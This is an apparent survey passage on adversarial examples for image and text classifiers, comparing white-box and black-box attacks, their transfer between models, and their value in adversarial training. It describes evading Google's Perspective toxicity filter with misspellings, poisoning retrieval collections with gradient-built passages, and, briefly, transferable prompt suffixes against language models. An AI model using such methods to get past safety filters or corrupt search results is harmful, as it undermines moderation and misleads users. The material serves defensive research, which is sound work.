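# White-box and black-box adversarial examples: how far they carry between models and how well they serve adversarial training

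## White-box and black-box examples, and how models are trained on them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong, although a person would still judge it correctly. The usual illustration is a photograph with a faint pattern of noise added, which looks the same to a person but makes the classifier name a different object. Changing a few characters can also change a text classifier's output. For language models that answer requests, the term also covers a prompt altered to get a response the model should refuse. Researchers showed that adversarial examples worked on simple spam filters in 2004, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to construct them for neural networks.

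In a white-box attack, the attacker can see the model's weights, the numbers set during training, and uses them to choose how to alter the input. A black-box attack does not use the target model's weights. A common view is that white-box examples are quick to find and change the input very little but mainly fool the model whose weights were used, while black-box examples change the input more and fool more models. The HEART library's documentation page *White- vs. Black-Box Attacks* describes gradient-based changes as minimal and "specific to the model". For text, *An Empirical Survey of Data Augmentation for Limited Data Learning in NLP* (Chen, Tam and colleagues, 2021) calls black-box methods "usually model-agnostic".

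Black-box examples are not necessarily better for adversarial training just because they are more general. Whether an example fools other models is a separate question from whether training on it protects a model against other attacks. Training on an example that fools every classifier could protect a model against only that one attack. An example that fools a single model might be more useful, if it exposes a weakness whose repair also protects against many other attacks.

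### How a gradient yields an example

Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the model's answer is far from the correct one. The gradient guides this adjustment by giving, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. An attacker leaves the weights alone and computes a gradient for the input instead. For a photograph, the sign of each entry shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel would push the model towards a mistake.

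An attack also needs a limit on how much it can change the input, since replacing the cat in a photo would change a cat detector's output without revealing a flaw in the detector. The perturbation budget is the largest change allowed, such as a maximum change per pixel or a maximum number of changed characters. For images, it is usually written as ε.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the simplest recipe, the fast gradient sign method. With *x* the input, *y* its correct label, θ the weights and *L* the loss, the altered input is

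$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The attack computes the gradient once, then moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction increases the model's loss. According to the paper, the attack works because these small changes add up. In a linear model with *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, it shifts the output by ε*mn*, which grows with the number of inputs even though no single input moves by more than ε. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 inputs. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, setting ε to a quarter of the range from black to white gave one simple classifier an error rate of 99.9% and a stronger network an error rate of 89.4%.

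A single step trusts the slope at the starting point, and the slope changes along the way. The stronger version takes several small steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

Here α is the step size, and Π is a projection that moves any point outside the budget back to the nearest permitted point. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, start it from a random point within the budget and treat it as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone. They found that 100,000 random restarts on the same image ended at very similar loss values, without outliers, though they concede that isolated points with higher loss could exist. The extra steps strengthen the attack. One of their networks,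 which had been trained to resist attacks, classified 56.1% of test images correctly under the one-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack with the same budget.

The sign method changes practically every pixel by the full amount allowed, which casts doubt on the idea that white-box examples "change little". An older method, L-BFGS, looks for the smallest change that works, but *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes it as quite slow. An attacker who has the weights can therefore make small changes and can work quickly, but not always with the same method. The size of the change is often just the limit the experimenter set.

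Text is harder to perturb, because there is nothing halfway between an *a* and a *b*. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses the gradient to rank possible character changes and then makes the best one. Another method leaves the text unchanged and adds a small change to the numbers that represent it inside the model. This continuous perturbation is easy to compute but may not correspond to any text a person could type.

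### Four things called black-box

Sources disagree about which attacks the term "black-box" covers, and those attacks have little in common. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) defines black-box attacks as those that rely on transfer, where an example made on one model also fools another. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes an attacker who feeds inputs to the target model and observes the outputs.

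The simplest kind of adversarial example is made by a fixed rule, such as swapping two letters at random, replacing a letter with one from a neighbouring key, or blurring an image. This requires no model and very little computation. Real attackers seem to favour such methods. NIST describes a study of a commercial phishing-page detector in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used cropping, masking and blurring rather than optimisation.

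In a query attack, the attacker submits an input, looks at the output, adjusts the input and tries again. If the target returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient from how the scores change. If it returns only a label, the attacker can search along the boundary where the label changes. According to NIST, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* (2023) finds that most black-box attacks are slower than white-box ones, which is true of query attacks but not of random typos. The attacker never sees the model's weights, but the resulting example is fitted to the queried model much as a gradient-based one would be, and nothing in the procedure selects for examples that also work on other models.

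An attacker can also run a white-box attack on a surrogate model, one open to inspection, and send the resulting image to the target. The same image is then a white-box example for the surrogate and a black-box example for the target. This attack often works. Kurakin and colleagues put the share of examples that carry over anywhere from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the two models and the data. Part of the usual explanation is that different models have similar decision boundaries. An attacker can improve the odds by requiring the example to fool several surrogates at once. With query access, the attacker can also train a surrogate to imitate the target.

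The last kind of example, a rewrite by a language model, applies only to text. Chen and colleagues describe models that replace words to suit their context, and paraphrases produced by translating a sentence into another language and back. The rewriting model's tendencies shape the result, but the target has no influence on it unless the attacker tries several rewrites on the target and keeps one that works. Some of the word-substitution attacks in the same survey do select replacements by their effect on the target's predictions, which makes them query attacks.

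So only fixed rules are independent of every model, and rewrites are independent of the target as long as nobody filters them. Independence describes how an example was made, so an independent example may fool few models or none.

### Training on the examples

Adversarial training puts such examples into a model's training data with the correct answers attached. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as one problem nested inside another:

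$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

*S* is the set of allowed alterations and δ is one of them. The inner part is the attack, which looks for the alteration that makes the loss on a given input as large as possible. The outer part is ordinary training, which chooses the weights θ that make this worst-case loss small on average over the data. In practice, for each batch, the trainer attacks every input and updates the weights on the results. If the inner search were perfect and the final loss close to zero, no alteration in *S* would fool the model. Real searches are approximate, however, and *S* contains only the alterations its designers thought of.

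The maximum in the formula depends on the weights θ. When training changes the weights, the alteration that was worst for the old ones may no longer be the worst, or even harmful, so trainers normally generate new examples throughout training. Goodfellow and colleagues describe this as continually updating the supply of examples "to make them resist the current version of the model".

The computation needed for each example matters because adversarial training uses so many of them. MNIST has 60,000 training images, so 25 passes with a fresh example for each image take 1.5 million examples. The one-step sign method needs 1.5 million gradient computations to make them, and the forty-step attack that Mądry and colleagues use on MNIST needs 60 million. A query attack that uses 1,000 queries per example would need 1.5 billion queries. Before the sign method, L-BFGS examples took so much computation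 that researchers could hardly experiment with adversarial training. For text, Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, used one gradient computation to choose a change for every word, which kept the running time to about three times that of ordinary training.

The alternative is to make a fixed set of examples once and reuse it. The computation needed to make the set does not grow with the number of training passes, so even slow attacks become practical. Random typos and unfiltered rewrites lose little effectiveness when reused, because they were never tailored to the model being trained. A trainer can still draw new typos on every pass, but this only adds variety. Gradient-based examples lose more, because they were computed for weights that have since changed. Examples borrowed from a surrogate model suit a fixed set, because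 the surrogate does not change.

As a control for the aim of the perturbation, Goodfellow and colleagues trained the same kind of network on digits with two versions of random noise, each with the same maximum size as their attack. These networks had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% against sign-method examples, hardly different from the 89.4% of a network with no such training. Training on fresh sign-method examples reduced the error to 17.9%. Random noise is as likely to lower the loss as to raise it, so most of it gives the model nothing difficult to learn from. This is a clear case of rule-made examples failing to protect against a gradient attack, though it comes from one small dataset, and pixel noise differs from other rule-made changes such as typos.

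Training on fresh examples does not guarantee robustness either. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on one-step examples with a large budget learned that narrow set of alterations and showed no resistance to the multi-step attack. Vivek, Mopuri and Babu (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Training*, saved copies of image classifiers throughout one-step training and attacked each finished model with examples made on its own earlier copies. The finished models did poorly, especially against examples from early in training. On this account, a model partly learns to have gradients that produce weak examples, which it can do without becoming hard to fool. They therefore made some of the training examples on the saved copies. These examples are a little less fresh but add variety, and the method avoids training separate surrogates beforehand.

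### What to measure

A fair comparison of attacks requires four measurements. The first is the resources each attack uses, which can be measured in gradient computations, queries or hours of running time. These units don't convert easily into one another, and training a surrogate model takes additional computation.

The size of a change is easy to measure for pixels and characters but much harder for a paraphrase, which may alter every word and keep the meaning. A comparison that lets one attack make larger changes than another cannot show which method is better, because larger changes do more damage.

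Transfer rates can be calculated in two ways. In *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023) count only the examples that fooled the surrogate, the model they were made on, and measure the share that also fool the target. Others report an attack success rate over all attempts. Suppose 500 of an attacker's 1,000 examples fool the surrogate, 250 of those also fool the target, and none of the other 500 fool the target. The transfer rate is 50% by the first measure and 25% by the second.

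The fourth measurement is the trained model's robustness, measured separately for attacks used in training and for other attacks. Kurakin and colleagues warn that adversarial training tends to fit the particular attack used and the particular limits on it, so a model trained to resist small changes to every pixel may still fail when someone makes large changes to the background. Clean accuracy, which is accuracy on unaltered inputs, should be measured too, because gaining robustness often lowers it.

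The results of Mądry and colleagues on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, show why a single robustness figure is not enough. Their network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training and 87.3% after training on seven-step white-box examples. The network trained on those examples scored 45.8% against a twenty-step white-box attack, 64.2% against seven-step examples made on a copy independently trained the same way, and 86.0% against examples made on a copy with ordinary training. White-box training evidently helped here against examples made on other networks, but it may not be the best training for that. *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019) found that PGD training was usually best against white-box attacks but did worse than training on weaker examples in many black-box tests.

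## Character edits against a news classifier and a toxicity filter

Ebrahimi and colleagues used HotFlip, their white-box method for changing characters, to attack a news classifier. They then compared training on HotFlip's edits with training on random ones. This was an early side-by-side test of white-box and black-box examples as training data. Another group later used HotFlip against filters for abusive comments, including a commercial one whose weights they could not see. Both experiments date from 2017 to 2019 and involve models far smaller than today's language models.

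### Scoring every swap from one gradient

HotFlip mainly targets a classifier that reads text character by character. It receives each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every character in the alphabet. The entry for the character present is 1 and all the others are 0. Replacing an *a* with a *b* therefore changes the *a* entry from 1 to 0 and the *b* entry from 0 to 1.

The classifier's arithmetic would also accept fractions, so the loss has a gradient for every entry, including the entries for characters that are absent. Computing it takes a forward pass, which runs the text through the model to get the loss, and a backward pass, which works back from the loss to the input. With $x_i^{(a)}$ as the entry for character *a* at position *i*, and *L* as the loss, the estimated effect of a swap is

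$$\text{score}(i,\, a \to b) = \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

If the gradient at the last letter of "mood" is 1.1 for *P* and 0.3 for *d*, replacing the *d* with a *P* scores 0.8, the difference between the two. One forward and one backward pass supply all the numbers needed to score every possible swap in the text this way. In one of the paper's examples, replacing this *d* with a *P* changed the classifier's answer on a news item about the Soweto township's 100th birthday from World at 57% confidence to Sci/Tech at 95%.

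HotFlip can also insert and delete characters. It treats each of these edits as a series of swaps, because an insertion moves every later character in the word one place to the right and a deletion moves them one place to the left. It adds up the scores of the swaps and scales the total down according to the number of swaps, since a longer series would otherwise have an advantage.

The scores are estimates because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, while a swap changes one entry from 0 to 1 and another from 1 to 0. One swap can also alter the effect of the next, so HotFlip recomputes the gradient as it goes. It chooses the sequence of swaps by beam search, which keeps several partly altered texts at each step because the best first swap may not belong to the best set of swaps. With a beam of ten, it scores all possible next swaps for each of ten texts, adds each score to the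 total for the swaps already made, and keeps the ten sequences with the highest totals.

For a text of 200 characters, an alphabet of 96 and a limit of ten edits, HotFlip with a beam of ten needs about 100 forward and 100 backward passes, one of each for every text in the beam at every step. An attacker without the gradient could instead run the classifier on every possible swap. Each text allows 200 × 95 = 19,000 swaps, so ten texts over ten steps would take about 1.9 million forward passes. A backward pass typically takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so trying every swap would take more than 6,000 times as much compute as HotFlip. This ratio overstates HotFlip's advantage over a practical query attack, because few black-box attackers would try every swap.

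### Training the news classifier

The test used AG News, a set of short news items in four categories, with 120,000 items for training and 7,600 for testing. The classifier combined a convolutional network, which detects short runs of characters, with an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sequence in order. HotFlip could change up to 10% of the characters in an item but, to preserve the meaning, could not turn a word into another vocabulary word.

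The attack could make the classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of the news items. It changed 4.18% of the characters on average, or about eight in a text of 200. The changes affected people much less. Crowd workers labelled 600 items, half of them altered, and their median accuracy was 87.49% on the originals and 85.71% on the altered ones.

A black-box attacker that queried the classifier with random character changes succeeded less often than one that used gradients. However, *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (2018) introduced DeepWordBug, which makes character edits without gradients, and found that its way of choosing words to alter worked better than a gradient-based baseline.

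Beam search was too slow for making training examples, so Ebrahimi and colleagues computed one gradient per item and made the highest-scoring swaps all at once, changing 20% of the characters. They trained one copy of the classifier on these examples, another on random character changes, and a third on continuous perturbations of each character's internal representation. They then used the full beam search to attack all three copies and an ordinary one.

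| Added to training | Error on unaltered items | Success rate of HotFlip |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Random character changes (black-box) | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Continuous perturbations (white-box) | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip swaps (white-box) | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on HotFlip swaps lowered the attack's success rate by almost 29 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for training on random changes. Random pixel noise had done equally little for the digit classifiers of Goodfellow and colleagues. The continuous perturbations also came from gradients but protected the model less than HotFlip's swaps, perhaps because they don't correspond to any text an attacker could submit.

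HotFlip training also gave the lowest error on unaltered items, whereas white-box training had made Mądry and colleagues' image classifier less accurate. The improvement over ordinary training is only about 47 of the 7,600 test items, so a second training run might not reproduce it.

The comparison favours HotFlip training, because HotFlip was also the test attack. Ebrahimi and colleagues did not try the trained classifiers against random typos, word swaps or examples made on another model, so their results do not measure robustness to unseen attacks. They trained only one architecture. Even after the best training, HotFlip still succeeded on more than two thirds of the items. They attribute this mainly to the test using beam search, which is a stronger attack than the quick one used in training.

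In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) later ran part of the missing test on a different model. They trained copies of BERT, a language model pretrained on a large body of text, to tell positive from negative film reviews. One set of copies was also trained on examples from Charmer, their own black-box attack. Charmer queries the model to find the positions where a change does the most damage, tries every character there and keeps the most damaging change. Another set was trained on examples from TextGrad, a white-box attack that uses gradients to replace whole words.

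They then attacked the trained models with single-character Charmer edits and with TextFooler. TextFooler, introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019), is a black-box attack that replaces words with near-synonyms.

| Added to training | Accuracy on unaltered reviews | Success rate of Charmer | Success rate of TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.43% | 64.02% | 95.16% |
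| Charmer (black-box, characters) | 87.20% | 20.34% | 95.17% |
| TextGrad (white-box, words) | 80.94% | 67.34% | 71.36% |

The protection depended on whether the training examples altered characters or words. Training on Charmer's character edits helped a great deal against Charmer but did nothing against word swaps. TextGrad is a white-box attack that uses gradients to swap words. Training on it helped against TextFooler, a black-box word-swap attack not used in training, but not against character edits. Training on TextGrad also lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews by more than eleven points.

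A black-box attack can change the input less than a white-box one. Against BERT on AG News, the black-box attack Charmer succeeded 98.51% of the time with 3.68 character edits on average, while the white-box attack TextGrad succeeded 85.85% of the time and altered about 55 characters. Part of the difference in characters changed arises because TextGrad replaces whole words, and each replacement alters several characters at once.

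A defence can also fail when the edits differ slightly from those its designers expected. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested one that maps words with similar spellings to the same representation. The Charmer attack succeeded 0.96% of the time when it obeyed the restrictions the designers had assumed, such as leaving the first and last letters of each word unchanged. When they dropped only the restriction to lowercase English letters, the success rate rose to 98.09%.

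Testing a classifier against known attacks cannot rule out a stronger attack. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) built a convolutional classifier for which they could prove, for some inputs, that no edit within a given limit would change the answer. On AG News, they certified a correct answer for 38.80% of items against any insertion, deletion or replacement of a single character, and for 13.93% against any two such edits. Real robustness may be higher, because some items without a proof may still withstand every edit within the limit.

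### The toxicity filter

HotFlip computes new gradients for every text it edits. In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) tested whether a network could learn to make similar edits without computing any gradients. They first trained their own toxicity filter, a character-level recurrent network that flagged rude or disrespectful comments, on about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussions that Alphabet had released for a competition.

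HotFlip with a beam of ten needed 4.5 swaps on average before the toxicity filter stopped marking a comment as toxic, while random swapping needed 56. About 15% of the comments consisted mostly of repeated profanities, which raised both averages. On the remaining comments, HotFlip needed 2.16 swaps and random swapping needed 24.57.

Gil and colleagues also tried a simpler use of the filter's internals. They put a random character at the position to which the filter's attention layer gave the most weight. This took 70.6 swaps, more than choosing the position at random. A slower version of HotFlip used the gradient only to shortlist swaps, then ran the filter on each to find the best one. It needed 3.2 swaps, which gives some idea of how much the gradient estimate misses, and took almost three times as long per comment as HotFlip with a beam of ten.

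To train the imitator, they ran these versions of HotFlip on 13,815 toxic comments and recorded each swap. The imitator, a second network, learned to predict from the text alone which position HotFlip would change and which of 96 characters it would put there. The best version learned from the slower HotFlip and needed 5.05 swaps per comment at 12 milliseconds each, about 60 milliseconds in all. HotFlip took 19 times as long with a beam of five and 39 times as long with a beam of ten. These figures leave out the time spent recording the swaps and training the imitator, so the method saves time only for someone who wants many examples.

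The imitator also made a black-box attack possible. Gil and colleagues attacked Perspective, a Google service that gives each comment a toxicity score between 0 and 1, without access to its underlying model. They used the imitator to edit 136 toxic comments until their own filter gave each a toxicity probability below 0.5, then sent the edited comments to Perspective. The imitator received no feedback from Perspective during editing.

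An average of five swaps per comment lowered the mean Perspective score from 0.9 to 0.67. The label changed for 42% of the comments, or about 57 of them. That figure includes comments that moved only from "toxic" to "uncertain", the label for scores between 0.3 and 0.7. In a separate check, people marked 87.6% of edited toxic comments as toxic, compared with 89.8% of unedited ones.

The result suggests that white-box examples can work on models other than the one they came from. The edits came from a network that had learned from a white-box attack on a small recurrent surrogate filter, and many of them also fooled Perspective, a commercial system the network had never queried. Transfer was limited, though, since more than half of the edited comments kept their label on Perspective even though all of them had fooled the surrogate.

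The set-up probably made transfer easier than it would be elsewhere, because the surrogate's training data came from the company behind the target. Most of the swaps in the published examples also misspell the offensive word itself, which any toxicity filter has to rely on.

It is also unclear how much the gradients contributed, because Gil and colleagues did not send Perspective any comments with random or handmade misspellings for comparison. Ebrahimi and colleagues mention earlier work in which adding spaces or dots between characters was enough to change Perspective's scores drastically, so a fixed rule for misspelling swear words might have done as well as the imitator. Gil and colleagues also did not test HotFlip's own edits on Perspective, so the imitator's edits may transfer better or worse than the ones it learned from. Little time remains to repeat the experiment, because Perspective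 will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

### From one classifier architecture to another

Because Perspective's model was hidden, the experiment could not show how a classifier's design affects transfer. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, measured this across 63 text classifiers, including recurrent networks, convolutional networks, and BERT and two related models. Their attacks replaced words with synonyms chosen without gradients, so these are black-box examples, selected for their effect on one source model.

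For each source model, they took 500 examples that had fooled it and counted how many also fooled other models. The average rates for one of the attacks on AG News were as follows.

| Made on | Fooled LSTMs | Fooled convolutional networks | Fooled BERT-type models |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| Convolutional network | 34.3% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT-type model | 35.7% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

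More than half of these black-box examples failed even on models of the same type as the source. BERT-type models were hard to fool with examples from the older networks, but examples from BERT-type models fooled the older networks about as often as examples from other older networks did. The transfer rate between two models therefore depends on which one the examples come from, so a single figure for the pair can mislead.

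The way a model splits text, into characters, words or pieces of words, affected transfer more than its architecture did. Examples made on character-based models fooled other models least often, at 26.8% on average, compared with 34.6% to 39.2% for examples made on models with other kinds of input. HotFlip's news classifier and Gil and colleagues' filter are both character-based, but Yuan and colleagues only replaced whole words, so their rates may not hold for character swaps.

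Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) point out in *Elephant in the Room* that a model that reads whole words usually treats a misspelled word as unknown. HotFlip's choice of letter then makes no difference, and only its choice of which word to misspell carries over.

For that reason, Xu and colleagues used HotFlip's word-level version when they compared white-box and black-box attacks on sentiment classifiers. They used HotFlip, TextFooler and a second white-box method, TYC, to make adversarial examples against two recurrent networks and a convolutional one, then tested the examples on BERT. All three attacks worked less well on BERT than on the model they had targeted. TextFooler, the only black-box method, did worst, and TYC did best.

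Xu and colleagues examined TextFooler's examples to see why they transferred poorly. TextFooler replaces as few words as possible and stops once the answer changes, which leaves the text only just on the wrong side of the source model's decision boundary. Another model's boundary is in a slightly different place, so the same text often falls on the correct side of it. TYC's examples transferred better but were less fluent and kept less of the original meaning. In this comparison, a small change went with poor transfer, as the common view would predict, but the black-box method's examples were the most narrowly fitted to their source model.

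Jin and colleagues, who created TextFooler, found the same weakness on long film reviews. They took reviews that had fooled one classifier and gave them to others, which still labelled between 74.9% and 90.2% of them correctly. The highest figure is for examples made on a convolutional network and given to BERT, which scored 90.9% on unaltered reviews. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which involves much shorter texts, the other models labelled only 49.4% to 67.7% correctly.

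Jin and colleagues also retrained BERT from scratch on its original training data plus examples that had fooled it. On short film reviews, its accuracy under a new TextFooler attack rose from 11.5% to 18.7%, a small gain given that training and testing used the same attack. The added examples came from a fixed set made on an earlier copy of BERT, whereas HotFlip training on AG News used fresh ones, which may explain part of the difference between the two results.

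An attacker can select for adversarial examples that transfer between models. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (2020) describes a search for phrases that mislead an LSTM on many inputs. The same phrases, found using only the LSTM, lowered the accuracy of a BERT classifier by 14% to 51%. A phrase that works across many texts cannot depend on the quirks of any single text, which may partly explain why it also works on another model.

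Yuan and colleagues attacked several models at once to find adversarial examples that transfer. They derived general word-replacement rules from an ensemble of six models, such as replacing "excellent" with "splendid" in a negative review. On AG News, the rules fooled the 63 classifiers 69.0% of the time on average without any queries, almost exactly as often as an attack that queried each classifier about 176 times per text. Both methods could replace up to 30% of the words. The rules succeeded only 33.0% of the time against BERT, compared with about 75% against LSTMs and convolutional networks, but the query attack did no better against BERT.

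Many of these rules replace a word common in one category of the training data with a synonym more typical of another. Yuan and colleagues tested this explanation by deriving a second set of rules from word counts alone. Those rules fooled the classifiers 39.6% of the time, so some transfer between classifiers seems to come from biases in their shared training data.

### Later uses of the gradient swap

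Ebrahimi and colleagues had already tried swapping whole words on a sentiment classifier, using the same gradient difference. To preserve meaning, they allowed only replacements with a similar sense and the same part of speech. These rules let them make only 41 adversarial examples with one or two swaps, covering 2% of the test sentences that the classifier had labelled correctly. The gradient ranks replacements quickly, but few of them preserve a sentence's meaning.

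Later work often dropped that requirement. Three of the HotFlip researchers applied the method to machine translation, and others used it to explain classifiers' decisions or generate more training data. Gradient-guided prompt suffixes for language models use a similar idea, and Gu and colleagues report that some of these suffixes transfer to closed commercial models.

Transfer worked much less well in search engines. Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, studied retrievers, models that turn queries and passages into vectors and return the passages whose vectors best match a query. The attacker starts with an ordinary passage of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) and replaces tokens one at a time until the passage matches many queries. At each step, the attacker uses the gradient to shortlist 100 replacements and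 then tests them on the retriever, for up to 5,000 steps. Generating one passage took about four hours on a graphics processor. Li and colleagues cut this to 15 minutes by targeting the average of a group of queries instead of each query separately.

They added 50 such passages to a collection of about 2.7 million. On the weakest retriever, at least one appeared in the top 20 results for more than 99% of the test queries. On the most resistant of the five retrievers compared, this happened for 7% to 12% of the queries, depending on the attack version. When Li and colleagues made passages on one retriever and tested them on another, most success rates were 0.0%.

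Li and colleagues suspect that the passages depend too closely on the source retriever's gradient and its token representations. The contrast with Perspective fits this explanation. An edit that gets a comment past one toxicity filter usually has to damage an offensive word, and other filters depend on that word too. A poisoned passage can be any string of tokens, and the published ones are gibberish, so nothing in the search favours features that a second retriever would share.

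## Image perturbations passed between convolutional networks and transformers

Most image classifiers belong to one of two families. A convolutional network slides small filters across a picture, so its first layers respond to patterns in neighbouring pixels. A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and combines information from all of them, even those far apart. A perturbation computed on one network often fails to fool a network from the other family, although attackers now have several ways to make it carry over.

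The recent experiments described here use photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes. Except where noted, each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 16 (a perturbation budget of 16/255). The attacker never queries the target model.

### A change fitted to one model

Two tiny models show why a perturbation can fail to transfer. Suppose each model takes four inputs, multiplies each by a weight and adds the results to get a score. Model A has the weights (3, −2, 1, 0.5) and model B has (2, 1, −3, 0.5). The attacker wants to lower the scores and may change each input by at most 0.1.

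To lower A's score as much as possible, the attacker lowers every input with a positive weight and raises the one with a negative weight. A's score falls by 0.1 × (3 + 2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.65. On B, the changes to the first and fourth inputs lower the score by 0.25. The changes to the second and third inputs raise it by 0.4, because B's weights there have the opposite sign to A's, so B's score rises by 0.15 overall.

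| Change computed on | Change to the four inputs | Effect on A | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.1, +0.1, −0.1, −0.1 | −0.65 | +0.15 |
| B | −0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1 | −0.05 | −0.65 |
| The average of A and B | −0.1, +0.1, +0.1, −0.1 | −0.45 | −0.45 |

The average of the two sets of weights is (2.5, −0.5, −1, 0.5). A change computed on it lowers both scores by 0.45, so the attacker accepts a fall in A's score that is 0.20 smaller in order to lower B's as well. Whether this matters depends on how far a score has to fall before the model's answer changes. If a fall of 0.4 is enough, the averaged change fools both models. If it takes 0.5, the averaged change fools neither, while the change computed on A still fools A.

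### Why some examples transfer

The two scorers suggest that an example transfers when the models' gradients point in similar directions. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) tested this on handwritten digits by searching for mutually perpendicular directions in which a small change would fool a network. For one pair of simple networks, about 44 such directions per image fooled the surrogate, and about 25 of those also fooled the target. For a pair of convolutional networks, about 15 fooled the surrogate and only two transferred. A single gradient step still transferred between the convolutional networks 68% of the time, so models don't need to share many directions for an attack to transfer.

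They also measured the distance between two networks' decision boundaries. When they moved a digit in an adversarial direction, it crossed the first network's boundary after a distance of 1.64 on average, and the second network's boundary was only 0.32 from that point. Their attack moved each image by a distance of 5, far enough to cross both. This fits the poor transfer of TextFooler's minimal edits. It also means that part of the apparent good transfer may just come from a large perturbation budget.

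Another explanation is that networks trained on the same images may learn the same fragile features, patterns that help to predict the label but that a small change can reverse. Tramèr and colleagues altered images of digits without using any model. They shifted each image a little towards the other class, using the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. A person could still read the digits easily, but accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a simple neural network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network.

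This fixed rule fooled several kinds of model, much as Yuan and colleagues' word-count rules did for text. But the convolutional network was the hardest to fool, so such simple averages explain only part of its weakness.

Tramèr and colleagues showed that two models can be accurate but fragile without sharing adversarial examples. They trained a linear model and a quadratic model, which can also use products of pixel values, to tell 3s from 7s. Both were more than 98% accurate, and adversarial examples transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They then gave two central pixels opposite signs in every 3 and matching signs in every 7. The product of the two pixels now identifies the digit perfectly, but the linear model cannot use this feature because it cannot compute products.

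Each model was still easy to fool with small changes, but the changes that worked were no longer the same. Altering the signs of the central pixels fooled the quadratic model but not the linear one, while ordinary gradient-based examples made for the linear model did not fool the quadratic one. Fooling both required adding the two changes together. The dataset is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real dataset behaves this way. The experiment shows that transfer depends on which features the models have learned, and that adversarial examples don't necessarily transfer between two models just because both are vulnerable.

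A third explanation concerns the shape of the loss around an adversarial example. If the example sits on a narrow peak, a second model whose peak lies slightly to one side may still classify it correctly. On a broad plateau, a small mismatch between the models matters less. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that searches for such plateaus. With the convolutional network Inception-v3 as the surrogate, this search raised the success rate against a vision transformer from 46.0% to 54.3%.

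That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of flatness. The new version computes four gradients at each sampled point instead of one, and it took almost four times as long. The terms that measure flatness have a weight of about 0.003 in the final formula, and the rest is a plain sum of the four gradients. Averaging over more nearby points may therefore explain much of the gain.

Changing the surrogate gives better evidence for smoothness. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compares more than a hundred transfer attacks under shared settings. Examples from one attack, which adjusts the surrogate's weights to make its loss smoother, fooled a vision transformer 60.0% of the time, compared with 14.5% for the basic attack that most methods in the benchmark build on.

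### Transfer within and between the two families

White-box examples transfer poorly without special measures. Wang and colleagues ran a ten-step gradient attack on ResNet-50, a convolutional network, using 1,000 images. The examples fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time. They fooled two other convolutional networks, VGG-16 and Inception-v3, 36.5% and 17.7% of the time, and the vision transformer ViT only 7.5% of the time. Even these low transfer rates may overstate the attack's effect, because they include any images that the target model would have misclassified unaltered.

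A one-step attack fooled ResNet-50 only 49.2% of the time but did better on VGG-16, at 54.6%. The additional steps in the multi-step attack fitted the perturbation more closely to ResNet-50, which made it less effective on other models.

*Frontend Response-Oriented Input Transformation for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured transfer in both directions with a much stronger attack, which computes gradients on distorted copies of the image. One of the target models, Swin, is a transformer that first combines information within local windows. The success rates were as follows.

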